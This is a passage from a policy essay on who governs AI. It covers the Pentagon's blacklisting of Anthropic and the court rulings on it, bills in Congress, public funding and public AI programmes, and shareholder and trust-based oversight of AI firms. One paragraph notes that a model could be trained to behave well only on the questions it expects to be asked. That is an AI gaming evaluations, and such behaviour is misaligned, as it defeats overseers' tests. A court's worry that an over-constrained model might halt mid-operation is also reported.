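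Her reading of the statute also matters to other suppliers. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* traces section 3252 to a 2011 defence law, which Congress passed out of concern about a global supply chain for information technology. On that history, the statute guards against covert sabotage, and officials can't use it to win a contract dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Buying from another supplier would seem to be such a measure.

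The Washington court read the 2018 act more broadly. Its majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority worried that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

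That dependence exists with every company that trains models for the military, so it gives no reason to single out Anthropic. Anthropic stood out because it stated its limits openly. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the act covered deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that Congress had not meant it to apply to a contractor that was honest about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

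The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems, including through contractors. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business, because Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties. In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not decided by mid-November.

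### Who should set limits on military AI?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Anthropic's managers. This is a good argument against letting a supplier decide how the armed forces operate, but it doesn't justify banning a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude to write its marketing. It supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which nobody disputed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and even the order by Judge Lin (2026) that first blocked the designation left the Pentagon free to switch.

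AFPI's argument also assumes that existing law sets the right limits. A clause that permits all lawful uses is only as strict as the law, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law had fallen behind. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements. A human analyst could use them to follow a few hundred people, while an AI model could follow everyone in a city. The purchase is lawful either way, but using the AI model gives the government a power that lawmakers may never have considered.

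The Pentagon got most of what it wanted. By 1 May it had reportedly agreed to use models from eight other companies on classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. Anthropic kept its principles but lost whatever influence its limits had on the Pentagon. One supplier can't restrain a buyer that has eight others unless those others insist on the same limits.

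A government could also use its buying power to protect the public. A defence department could require every supplier to record when officials search for information about Americans and to give those records to an independent inspector. It could also refuse to buy any weapon that selects and attacks people without human approval. The inspector could discover a breach more easily than was possible under Anthropic's terms. But the next secretary could remove these clauses from new contracts, just as Hegseth ordered officials to add his.

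Governments can also act without buying anything. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone until Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. The Pentagon had threatened Anthropic for weeks without getting the company to change its terms, but the Commerce order left no room for negotiation.

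### What Congress could do

The Congressional Research Service lists three main options for Congress. Congress could investigate how far the Pentagon's power to designate a company extends and how using it affects innovation. It could pass laws on sensitive uses of AI, such as public surveillance. Or it could wait for the courts.

Waiting for the courts would leave open the most important question, whether the army should have autonomous weapons. The courts are deciding whether the government may punish Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and the appeals could take years. Hearings would help the public understand what happened but would not bind the Pentagon.

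Legislation would change what Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause permits. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would stop the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch, kill people with drones without explicit human authorisation, or conduct mass surveillance. If Congress passed it, the clause would exclude those uses for every supplier, and Anthropic would have much less reason to write its own limits. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a human commander to keep final authority over any use of force with autonomous weapons, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict surveillance, nuclear uses and fully autonomous weapons. All these limits would be difficult to enforce when the evidence is classified.

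The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends putting such limits in the yearly defence bill, which is harder for a president to veto than a separate bill. A more modest bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports would help Congress see how the armed forces use AI, but would not prohibit anything.

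Congress could also limit the punishment. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing, describes a proposal in a defence bill to bar the Pentagon from designating an American company for turning down contract terms. The ban would answer Henderson's warning if it covered the 2018 act as well as section 3252. A company could then refuse and lose only the contract, and the government would have to offer better terms or find another supplier.

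### Paying for safety directly

A government can also pay people to make AI safer instead of attaching safety terms to money meant for something else. It can give a grant before the work starts, offer a prize for the first good result, or promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

Britain's Alignment Project gives grants for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Grants suit this research because nobody can describe the finished result in advance, and private investors rarely profit from a finding that everyone can use. Even a small amount of public money can matter. A $100 million programme would equal one dollar for every $6,000 of American AI investment in 2026, and an eighth of the potential value of the Pentagon's four AI contracts. Yet it would fund 200 researchers for a year if each cost $500,000, including computing time.

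The drawback of a grant is that the government pays whether or not the work succeeds. Suppose it wants software that detects attempts to steal model weights, and each attempt to develop it costs $30 million. Half of the companies that apply have a 40% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance, but officials can't tell which is which. If they fund every applicant, a quarter of the projects succeed on average, and the government pays $120 million for each success.

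Suppose the government instead makes an advance purchase commitment, promising $100 million to any company whose software passes a set test. The stronger companies go ahead because they expect to receive $40 million on average, while the weaker ones expect $10 million and stay out. The government pays nothing for failures, and it learns which companies believe in their own work, which they had no reason to reveal when applying for a grant. If officials could identify the stronger companies themselves, grants would be cheaper, at $75 million per success instead of $100 million.

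A shared prize costs the government less when several companies succeed, but it may attract fewer of them. If two of the stronger companies compete for a $100 million prize, and share it if both succeed, each can expect to win $32 million on average, which just covers the cost of development. With three competitors, each can expect only $26 million, so one of them would do better to drop out.

With either a prize or a purchase commitment, a small company such as Sorrel, the invented start-up that makes theft-detection software, still needs $30 million before it can earn anything. Investors will lend against the government's promise only if they trust it, so the government should set aside the promised money in advance and let an independent body run the test. Otherwise a new minister could cancel the purchase or make the test harder after Sorrel has spent the $30 million.

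Testing the product is the harder part of an advance purchase. Officials can test theft-detection software by hiring skilled attackers to try to get past it, and can change the methods from one test to the next. They can't test an AI model's intentions so easily, because a developer could train its model to behave well on the kinds of questions it expects officials to ask, and the model might still behave badly elsewhere. Advance purchases therefore suit security equipment and monitoring software better than alignment research, at least until researchers have tests that a model can't pass just by behaving well when it is watched.

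Money for outside researchers is easier to justify than money for the laboratories' own safety teams. If the government gives a laboratory's safety team $10 million and the laboratory then cuts its own funding for the team by $8 million, the public has paid $10 million for $2 million of extra safety work. Officials can ask for the accounts, but those won't show what the laboratory would have spent without the grant.

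## Would publicly built AI widen access and accountability?

A government can build some of what it needs instead of trying to influence private AI companies. The United States, the European Union, Switzerland and India all have public AI programmes, but private companies own many of the machines these programmes use or plan to use.

### The case for a public option

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) make their case for public AI in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, a reply to Senator Sanders's bill. They share the senator's aims but think that owning shares in AI companies would tie the government to the companies' profits. They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

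One proposal would raise money for the public through taxes, such as a tax on data centres' energy use, and shape the technology through an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions would develop and run their own models under democratic control. Companies could still sell AI, but they would have to match or beat the public version to win customers.

Their energy tax has a weaker form of the problem they see in shareholding, because a government that taxes data centres' electricity collects more when companies build more data centres. Norway also gets much of its oil income from taxes, so its example counts against relying on a tax as well as against owning shares. The public option avoids this problem because its budget needn't depend on how well private companies do.

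Anyone can download an open model, but Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* that running a large one still takes expensive chips, and that the company that released it can choose not to release the next one. They cite reports that Meta will release no more models in its open Llama family after Llama 4, and that Alibaba ended free access to its coding tool in April 2026. They want public money to pay for running and improving open models as well as training them, and publicly accountable institutions to host them. Several of them work for organisations that build or promote public AI, so they have an interest in the answer.

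A third argument is that publicly built AI would make a state less dependent on foreign suppliers. When Anthropic switched off two of its models for 18 days to comply with the Commerce Department's order, a foreign ministry that had built its work around them would have had to wait or find another supplier. A state that has a copy of a model and its own machines can keep using both, whatever a foreign company or government decides. It would still need new chips eventually, and most of those come from American companies.

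### Four layers, four sets of decisions

A state can make some layers of an AI system public and leave others private.

| Layer | What someone has to decide | A public example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Who may use the chips, for how long and at what price | Europe's shared supercomputers |
| Data | What to collect, and who may use it | AIKosh, India's platform for datasets |
| Models | What the model learns from, how it should behave and who may copy it | Apertus, from Switzerland |
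| Services | Which tasks to offer, and what to do with users' information | The translation system of the Swiss canton of Ticino |

A government that controls one layer of AI doesn't necessarily control the others. The Indian government pays part of the bill for computing time but mostly doesn't own the chips, according to the blog veda.ng. It signs up private cloud companies and sends them approved users. In Switzerland, public institutions own the supercomputer and develop the model, so they have far more control.

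### Money announced and machines running

Announcements give a poor idea of what people can use.

| Programme | Announced | Committed or spent | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Awarded in September 2026 | More than 800 projects supported since 2024 |
| European gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion committed | None |
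| Apertus | More than 10 million chip-hours | Enough to train and release the model | Government, newsroom and research users |
| India's AI programme | ₹10,372 crore ($1.2 billion) over five years | ₹276 crore ($32 million) spent by December 2025 | About 7,400 chips in early 2026 |

#### The United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The resource gives researchers access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. NSF says the resource has supported over 800 projects and thousands of innovators and students. GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it permanent.

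Accounts of the new operations centre's budget differ. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported a plan to spend $35 million a year for up to five years. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center as $35 million over five years. Granted's figure is probably right, because the article was published after the award and cites the award number. That is $7 million a year for coordination, training and support rather than buying chips.

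Researchers depend partly on donated computing time. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is only as much as about 114 chips would supply by running all year.

#### Europe

The EU funds 19 "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers. Even the most advanced will mainly be able to develop mid-sized models, according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which created the legal basis for much larger "gigafactories".

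In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Of the planned €30 billion, about €10 billion is supposed to come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). Only about €1 billion had been committed at that point. In January, ten member states had said that they supported the plan but wanted several concerns resolved before bidding opened (Council of the EU, 2026). In mid-November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced that they would bid together for a site in the Nordic-Baltic region (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

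#### Switzerland

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the AI model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released it in September 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use, with its training data, code and methods open to inspection. The work used more than 10 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. Version 1.5, from July 2026, can also process images and audio.

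Making a model public doesn't give everyone the means to run it. A non-profit that offers Apertus online had set aside 115,000 chip-hours to run the model at its launch, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). About thirteen chips running continuously could provide that in a year. CSCS has since started a service for its own users and Swiss academics.

#### India

India approved its AI programme in March 2024. A parliamentary committee found that the government spent ₹19 crore in the first financial year and ₹257 crore in the second, up to December 2025, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). Together, these sums are less than 3% of the five-year total. Officials blamed the time they needed to set up institutions and write guidelines.

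The government has promised much more than it has paid. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, a page on the scheme's official portal, lists ₹1,326 crore ($152 million) in allocated computing subsidies. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) describes an earlier total of over ₹1,100 crore as disbursed, but the whole programme had received only ₹401 crore by February 2026, so most of the subsidy could not yet have been paid.

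The government advertises more than 38,000 chips, but reports suggest that far fewer are in use. Veda.ng cites a report in The Economic Times that cloud companies had committed 33,099 chips, officials had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) gives a similar share and attributes the low use to slow allocation, long set-up times and companies that couldn't afford their part of the bill.

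Use may have risen since. In August the government said it had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and 20 proposals for Indian models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that by October Indian developers were struggling to get enough chips, memory and power.

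### Ten million chip-hours against a company's data centre

Alps has more than 10,000 chips, so the ten million chip-hours used for the Swiss models would occupy the whole machine for more than five weeks. xAI's first Memphis data centre had about 200,000 chips by mid-2025 and could supply the same number of chip-hours in a little over two days.

A European gigafactory would be much closer to the companies' scale, though still smaller than their largest sites. The 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster that OpenAI will help operate in Abu Dhabi could hold roughly 500,000 advanced chips, assuming each needs about two kilowatts. The smallest permitted gigafactory would have about 100,000, roughly as many as should fit in Stargate's first 200 megawatts.

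Chips explain only part of the difference between public and private models. The largest original version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek trained V3, a more capable model, with about half as many operations. V3 activates only a small part of the model for each token, whereas the Swiss team used a simpler design and only appropriately licensed data. More chips would have helped Apertus, but so would more engineers experienced in training large models.

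### Which goals need a frontier model?

Much of what governments want from AI doesn't require one of the most capable models. Ticino's administration uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents between languages such as Italian, German and Ukrainian without sending them to a commercial provider (EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). CSCS (2026) reports that a Basel newsroom uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves, and that medical researchers have built on it. Researchers who want to study how a model works internally need access to its weights more than they need top performance.

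Defending computer networks against attackers who have the best models probably requires a frontier model. Testing those models for dangerous abilities requires access to them, but a government can get that access by law or contract without building its own model.

The public option is also meant to put pressure on companies, but how much it does so depends on the task. Suppose a city can run a public model for translation at a cost of $100,000 a year, and Bramble's model is worth $30,000 more to the city. Bramble can't charge more than $130,000, and it will have to charge less if it also wants to train on the city's documents, because the city can refuse. Bramble faces no such limit when it sells a model for finding security holes in software, where the public model may be of little use. Apertus can therefore limit the prices and terms companies set for ordinary office work, but not for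 the most advanced systems, where Sanders and Schneier's worries about concentrated power are most serious. CSCS quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

If a public model reached the frontier, openness would conflict with security. The EU's regulation allows free computing time for projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" and requires them to make the results widely available. Anyone who downloaded such a model, including a hostile army, could remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall it. This matters little for Apertus, because stronger models are already free to download. Tan and colleagues accept that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers and underfunded organisations can't keep paying for safety work. Governments could fund this work, but India has set aside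 only about 0.2% of its programme's budget for safe and trusted AI, according to veda.ng.

### Who gets the computing time?

#### Europe's public third

The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. The companies that build and run the site pay the rest. Each funder gets computing time in proportion to its contribution, so if the EU and the host country pay 17% each, the public gets 34% of the time and the companies decide how to use the other 66%.

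The EU can also pay by promising in advance to buy computing time. It would then have a contract for access but own none of the machines.

The governing board of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, decides how to use the EU's share of computing time. Access is free for public bodies, for small companies working on their own innovation, and for businesses with certain EU-funded research projects. If one type of user gets far more or less time than its demand justifies, the board has to correct the imbalance.

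Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body of the Commission and the member states that paid for it. This body must approve changes of control, major changes of purpose, and deals with foreign users that might threaten the EU's security or interests. These powers are much like those of a golden share. The body could stop the companies from selling the site to a foreign buyer, but couldn't make them serve hospitals before banks during their 66% of the time.

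#### India's committee

India divides requests for chips by size, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science whose project has support from Amazon Web Services. Established researchers get automatic approval for unsubsidised requests of up to 5,000 chip-hours and 50 chips, if chips are available. For the same requests, students need a sponsor at their institution and start-ups need approval from a government-backed centre. A committee reviews all larger requests and every request for a subsidy, which can cover up to 40% of the cost. It judges the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, as well as the team's experience.

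The term "national importance" gives the committee a lot of discretion. Many kinds of user can apply for the computing subsidy, but according to Takshashila, over 85% of it has gone to developers of Indian generative models.

Critics disagree about whether that is a mistake. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY, who would give the chips to a few strong developers because scale matters so much for frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, would start with basic grants that are easy to get for researchers in safety and Indian languages, because institutions with staff to write proposals otherwise have an advantage. Supporting one large effort can displace many small projects. The ten million chip-hours used for the Swiss models would supply 2,000 projects at India's limit for small requests.

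Some practical rules matter as much as the selection criteria. A start-up consultant told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to adapt a model, because the work may not finish in time. The advertised price of ₹65 an hour applies only to less powerful chips. An H100, which developers use for training, costs ₹134 to ₹153 an hour before any subsidy.

### How can a refused applicant object?

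Users have few ways to challenge a decision. The EU's regulation sends disputes over a gigafactory's hosting agreement to the Court of Justice, but a start-up that the board turns down isn't a party to that agreement. The article on gigafactories gives the start-up no right of appeal, so it would have to rely on general EU law or on whatever rules the board adopts later. The operator must give the board a yearly audit report and data on how people used the EU's computing time, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish either.

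India is better at publishing its decisions. The committee's approvals and subsidy rates come out every month, and the official register has columns for each recipient's chips, subsidy and deadline for starting work. A rejected applicant can at least see who won. But the register has no column for results, so the public can't tell what a subsidy achieved.

In the United States, San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) promises clear procedures for requests and channels for feedback, which are useful but give users no right to have a decision reconsidered. Reliance on donors may also be a problem. OpenAI is one of the partners, and a researcher using its donated services might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the company. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, but researchers using a public supercomputer would not have this reason to hold back.

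A programme could run a simple appeals process by setting aside 5% of its computing time for applicants who succeed in a second review by different experts. Successful appeals then wouldn't take chips away from current users.

### What happens when the government changes?

The American resource has survived one change of president, even while the new administration was cutting other science funding. GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reported that the resource began under President Biden and that President Trump's AI plan included the operations centre. NSF presents the programme as supporting American leadership in technology, which both administrations wanted, and this probably helped it survive.

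A European government can't cancel the gigafactory regulation on its own, and the EU keeps its machines or its right to computing time for at least five years after a site opens. But the law protects existing agreements and does little for uncommitted money. A programme can also shrink without a change of government, as India's did. Its 2025–26 budget fell from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore during the year, and for 2026–27 the ministry requested ₹2,000 crore and received ₹1,000 crore.

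Open models survive political changes better than hosted services do. If Switzerland stopped funding Apertus, Ticino could keep using its copy, and another university could continue developing it. The model would slowly become outdated, but no minister could withdraw existing copies or secretly change how they answer questions. A chatbot that exists only on a government's servers lacks this protection, so whoever controls the government could use it to spread propaganda or monitor its users.

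### Would public systems fall behind?

So far, public language models have been well behind the leading ones. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European institutions, has access to more than ten million chip-hours, yet Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models "unremarkable" compared with models from companies such as DeepSeek. They think Europe divided its resources among too many separate models, including French, Finnish and Swedish ones. A jointly owned international project might avoid that.

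Public projects have done better with smaller, specialised models. The non-profit LAION used public supercomputers to train a model that links sounds to text. It had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, compared with 6 million for a popular small Llama model. Downloads are a rough measure because software can fetch a model automatically, but they suggest that developers use good public models.

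### Would they duplicate private work?

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) objects that computing power takes over 40% of India's AI budget, although competition lowers its price every year without public money. He would spend more on data in India's many languages. The October shortage shows that buyers can't count on cheap chips every year, but his comparison is still persuasive. A chip is nearly worthless after about eight years, while good recordings of a little-used language can help train every later generation of models. AIKosh gets about 2% of the programme's budget. According to PIB, the government's press office, it had 11,000 registered users in December 2025 and 7,541 datasets by February 2026, though neither figure shows how good the data is.

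### Who would sell the chips?

Most of the equipment money will go to companies that already dominate the industry. Europe's gigafactories will use American chips. In India, 14 companies won bids to supply chips from makers including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google, and they will probably offer capacity to foreign customers too, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Sanders and Schneier similarly think technology companies often use "sovereign AI", the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure, to sell to governments, which then pay without getting control.

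A public programme can be worthwhile even if it buys its chips from Nvidia, because it still decides who uses them, just as a public hospital that buys scanners from private companies still decides whom to treat. The EU allows gigafactories to buy chips through joint contracts, which might get them a better price, though a large order gives buyers less bargaining power when the supplier can already sell everything it makes.

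Governments have more control over what recipients of computing time give back. India reportedly agreed to pay ₹99 crore ($11 million) of the start-up Sarvam's ₹247 crore bill for six months' use of 4,096 H100 chips, on terms that could give the government a 1–2% stake. In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service for running open models, including several from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think it is fair to ask what the company owes in return for public support. A stake that small would give the public almost no say in whether Sarvam launches such a service. A government that wanted more could make the computing time conditional on releasing the resulting model or serving public bodies at cost.

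## Can private investors steer AI companies toward safety?

Private investors supply most of the money for AI, and some of them want the companies they fund to take fewer risks. An investor can refuse to invest, set conditions before investing, vote as a shareholder, propose a shareholder resolution, or sell their stake. These actions have little effect if the company can easily find other investors who demand less.

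| What the investor does | When it can change the company's conduct | When it probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to fund | The company is short of money and few others would invest | Investors want more shares than the company is selling |
| Sets terms first | The investor offers a price that others won't match | A rival offers nearly as much without the terms |
| Votes | Shareholders decide the matter and the vote is close | The founders hold most of the votes |
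| Proposes a resolution | Managers would rather act than argue in public | Few other shareholders support it |
| Sells | Many holders sell just before the company issues new shares | Less worried buyers take the shares at about the same price |

### How much safety can an investor buy?

Suppose Bramble, an AI company, is worth $1 billion and wants to raise $100 million. One investor accepts that valuation, which would give it 9.1% of the company, but insists on a yearly safety test by outsiders. Another doesn't require a test but values Bramble at only $950 million, so it would get 9.5%. Taking the second offer would cost Bramble's existing owners an extra 0.43% of a company worth $1.1 billion, or about $4.8 million. If they care only about money, they will agree to the tests only if these cost less than that. An investor who wants an expensive condition has to outbid everyone else by at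 least as much as the condition costs.

Refusing to invest has little effect on a popular company. At Anthropic's listing, investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, so they would have had to withdraw about 85% of those orders before any shares went unsold at that price. Investors often order more than they expect to get, which exaggerates demand, but even half the orders would have covered the shares on offer more than three times.

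Selling a company's existing shares takes no money from the company. It can lower the share price, and after a 10% fall the company would have to issue 11% more shares to raise the same sum. But the sale would not reduce the company's profits, so other investors would have a reason to buy the cheaper shares until the price recovered. The seller would also give up its vote.

### Shareholder votes on AI

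Investors who keep their shares can try stewardship instead. *AI Stewardship in Motion*, a February 2026 report on early adopters, covers voting policies, published expectations and talks with companies. Shareholders in American companies can also put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most such proposals are advisory, so managers can legally ignore them even if a majority votes in favor.

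Shareholder support for AI proposals has fallen at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. It averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The most popular AI proposal of 2026, which received 18.4% support at Amazon, asked how the company would meet its climate targets despite the energy its data centres use. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that all three companies received a version of this proposal and replied that they already published enough information.

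Founders' extra votes explain part of these results. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 53% of the votes through shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the other shareholders voted by assuming that every ten-vote share went against the proposals. The proposal on AI training data got 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes. Excluding the 8.36 billion votes of the ten-vote shares, its estimated support was 1.51 billion of 4.01 billion votes, or about 38%.

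| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official result | Without the ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 96% |
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Report on the risks of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 12% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |

The founders' votes blocked equal voting rights, but every AI proposal would have failed even if those votes had not been counted. At Meta, where the founder controls 60.8% of the votes, the training-data proposal got 10.2% (*Meta AGM Results*), or roughly a quarter of everyone else's votes. An AI proposal at IBM, which has no founder shares, got only 2.4%, according to Boardroom Alpha.

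Glass Lewis thinks investors will not overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Many investors may also expect safety measures to cost them money. Passing the four AI proposals at Alphabet would have achieved little, because three called for a report, the fourth called for a change to a committee's duties, and none called for the company to test or delay a model.

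A proposal can influence a company even if it loses the vote. SHARE, the Canadian non-profit that published *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026), filed a proposal on behalf of a church pension plan for Alphabet's audit committee to oversee AI risks, including risks to users' human rights. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, eight months before the vote, and cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. The new committee met once that year. Investors' earlier complaints may have prompted Alphabet to create it, but a company spending $91 billion a year on equipment and buildings had other reasons to want one.

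Investors may also find it harder to get their proposals put to a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals, and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, agreed on five. The SEC stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none of them reached a vote.

### What Norway's fund expects, and how it votes

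Norway's sovereign wealth fund has an unusually good reason to care about AI accidents because it owns almost 1.5% of the world's listed shares. It would share in an AI company's profits, but it would also lose money if an accident damaged other companies. Tangen, the fund's chief executive, and Smith Ihenacho, its head of governance, warn that AI may bring "severe and uncharted risks" to companies and society. They want boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to explain how they use it and to manage its risks under human supervision.

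The fund rarely votes against a board to back up its expectations. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* reports that the fund opposes the board on 5% of proposals, though it opposes at least one item at about a third of meetings. IPE reports that the fund voted at 10,873 meetings in 2025 and backed 73 shareholder proposals on sustainability, down from 160 the year before. Its standard reason for opposing such a proposal is that the company has no significant gaps in how it manages or reports the risk.

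Norway's fund made an exception in June 2026 for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. The fund supported every shareholder proposal there, including one for a review of the company's effects on human rights, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026). Palantir's founders have special shares that can give them just under half the votes, so the proposals had little chance of passing.

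The fund's size gives it little influence in votes like these. If it owns its usual 1.5% of Alphabet's listed shares, it has about 0.6% of the votes. The fund acknowledges that it speaks as a minority shareholder. Its private meetings may achieve more than its votes, but outsiders can seldom tell.

### Companies that promise to serve the public

Some AI companies have tried to solve the opposite problem, that investors might push a careful company to take more risks. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose in its charter.

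This protects directors who give up profit much better than it protects the public. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by Bramble's model could sue for the harm, but couldn't sue the directors for giving public safety too little weight. Courts also leave the balance to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. If Bramble's directors read a warning about a new model and still release the model to keep up with a rival, they have probably met their duty.

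A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had quietly stopped being a benefit corporation the year before.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that pays no profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' special share, with 50.1% of general votes, normally decides the other three seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of share, only one of which the public could buy at the listing. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that these ordinary shareholders would decide a general vote only if the founders deadlocked, because the founders' share would then generally follow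 the ordinary shareholders' votes.

The Trust influences Anthropic's decisions indirectly. Popular AI reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model, the trustees could appoint directors who would stop it, but they couldn't stop it themselves. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he has seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave such a decision to the board. Before the listing, the Trust also had a right to advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

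The Trust also lost its board majority in May 2026, when one of its directors resigned, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties. Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors couldn't outvote Amodei if the other two shareholder-chosen directors sided with him.

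Outsiders know little about the rules that bind the trustees. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust's terms were still secret days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. For now, the arrangement protects Anthropic from outside investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's leaders.

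The trustees' power over the board also exempts Anthropic from some stock exchange rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic's committee for nominating directors doesn't have to be fully independent, and that the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. The Trust chose both members of a separate safety and risk committee.

There is no public case of the Trust blocking or changing a decision about a model. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, but Amodei led that refusal, and nobody has reported that the trustees had to insist. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

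### The OpenAI Foundation

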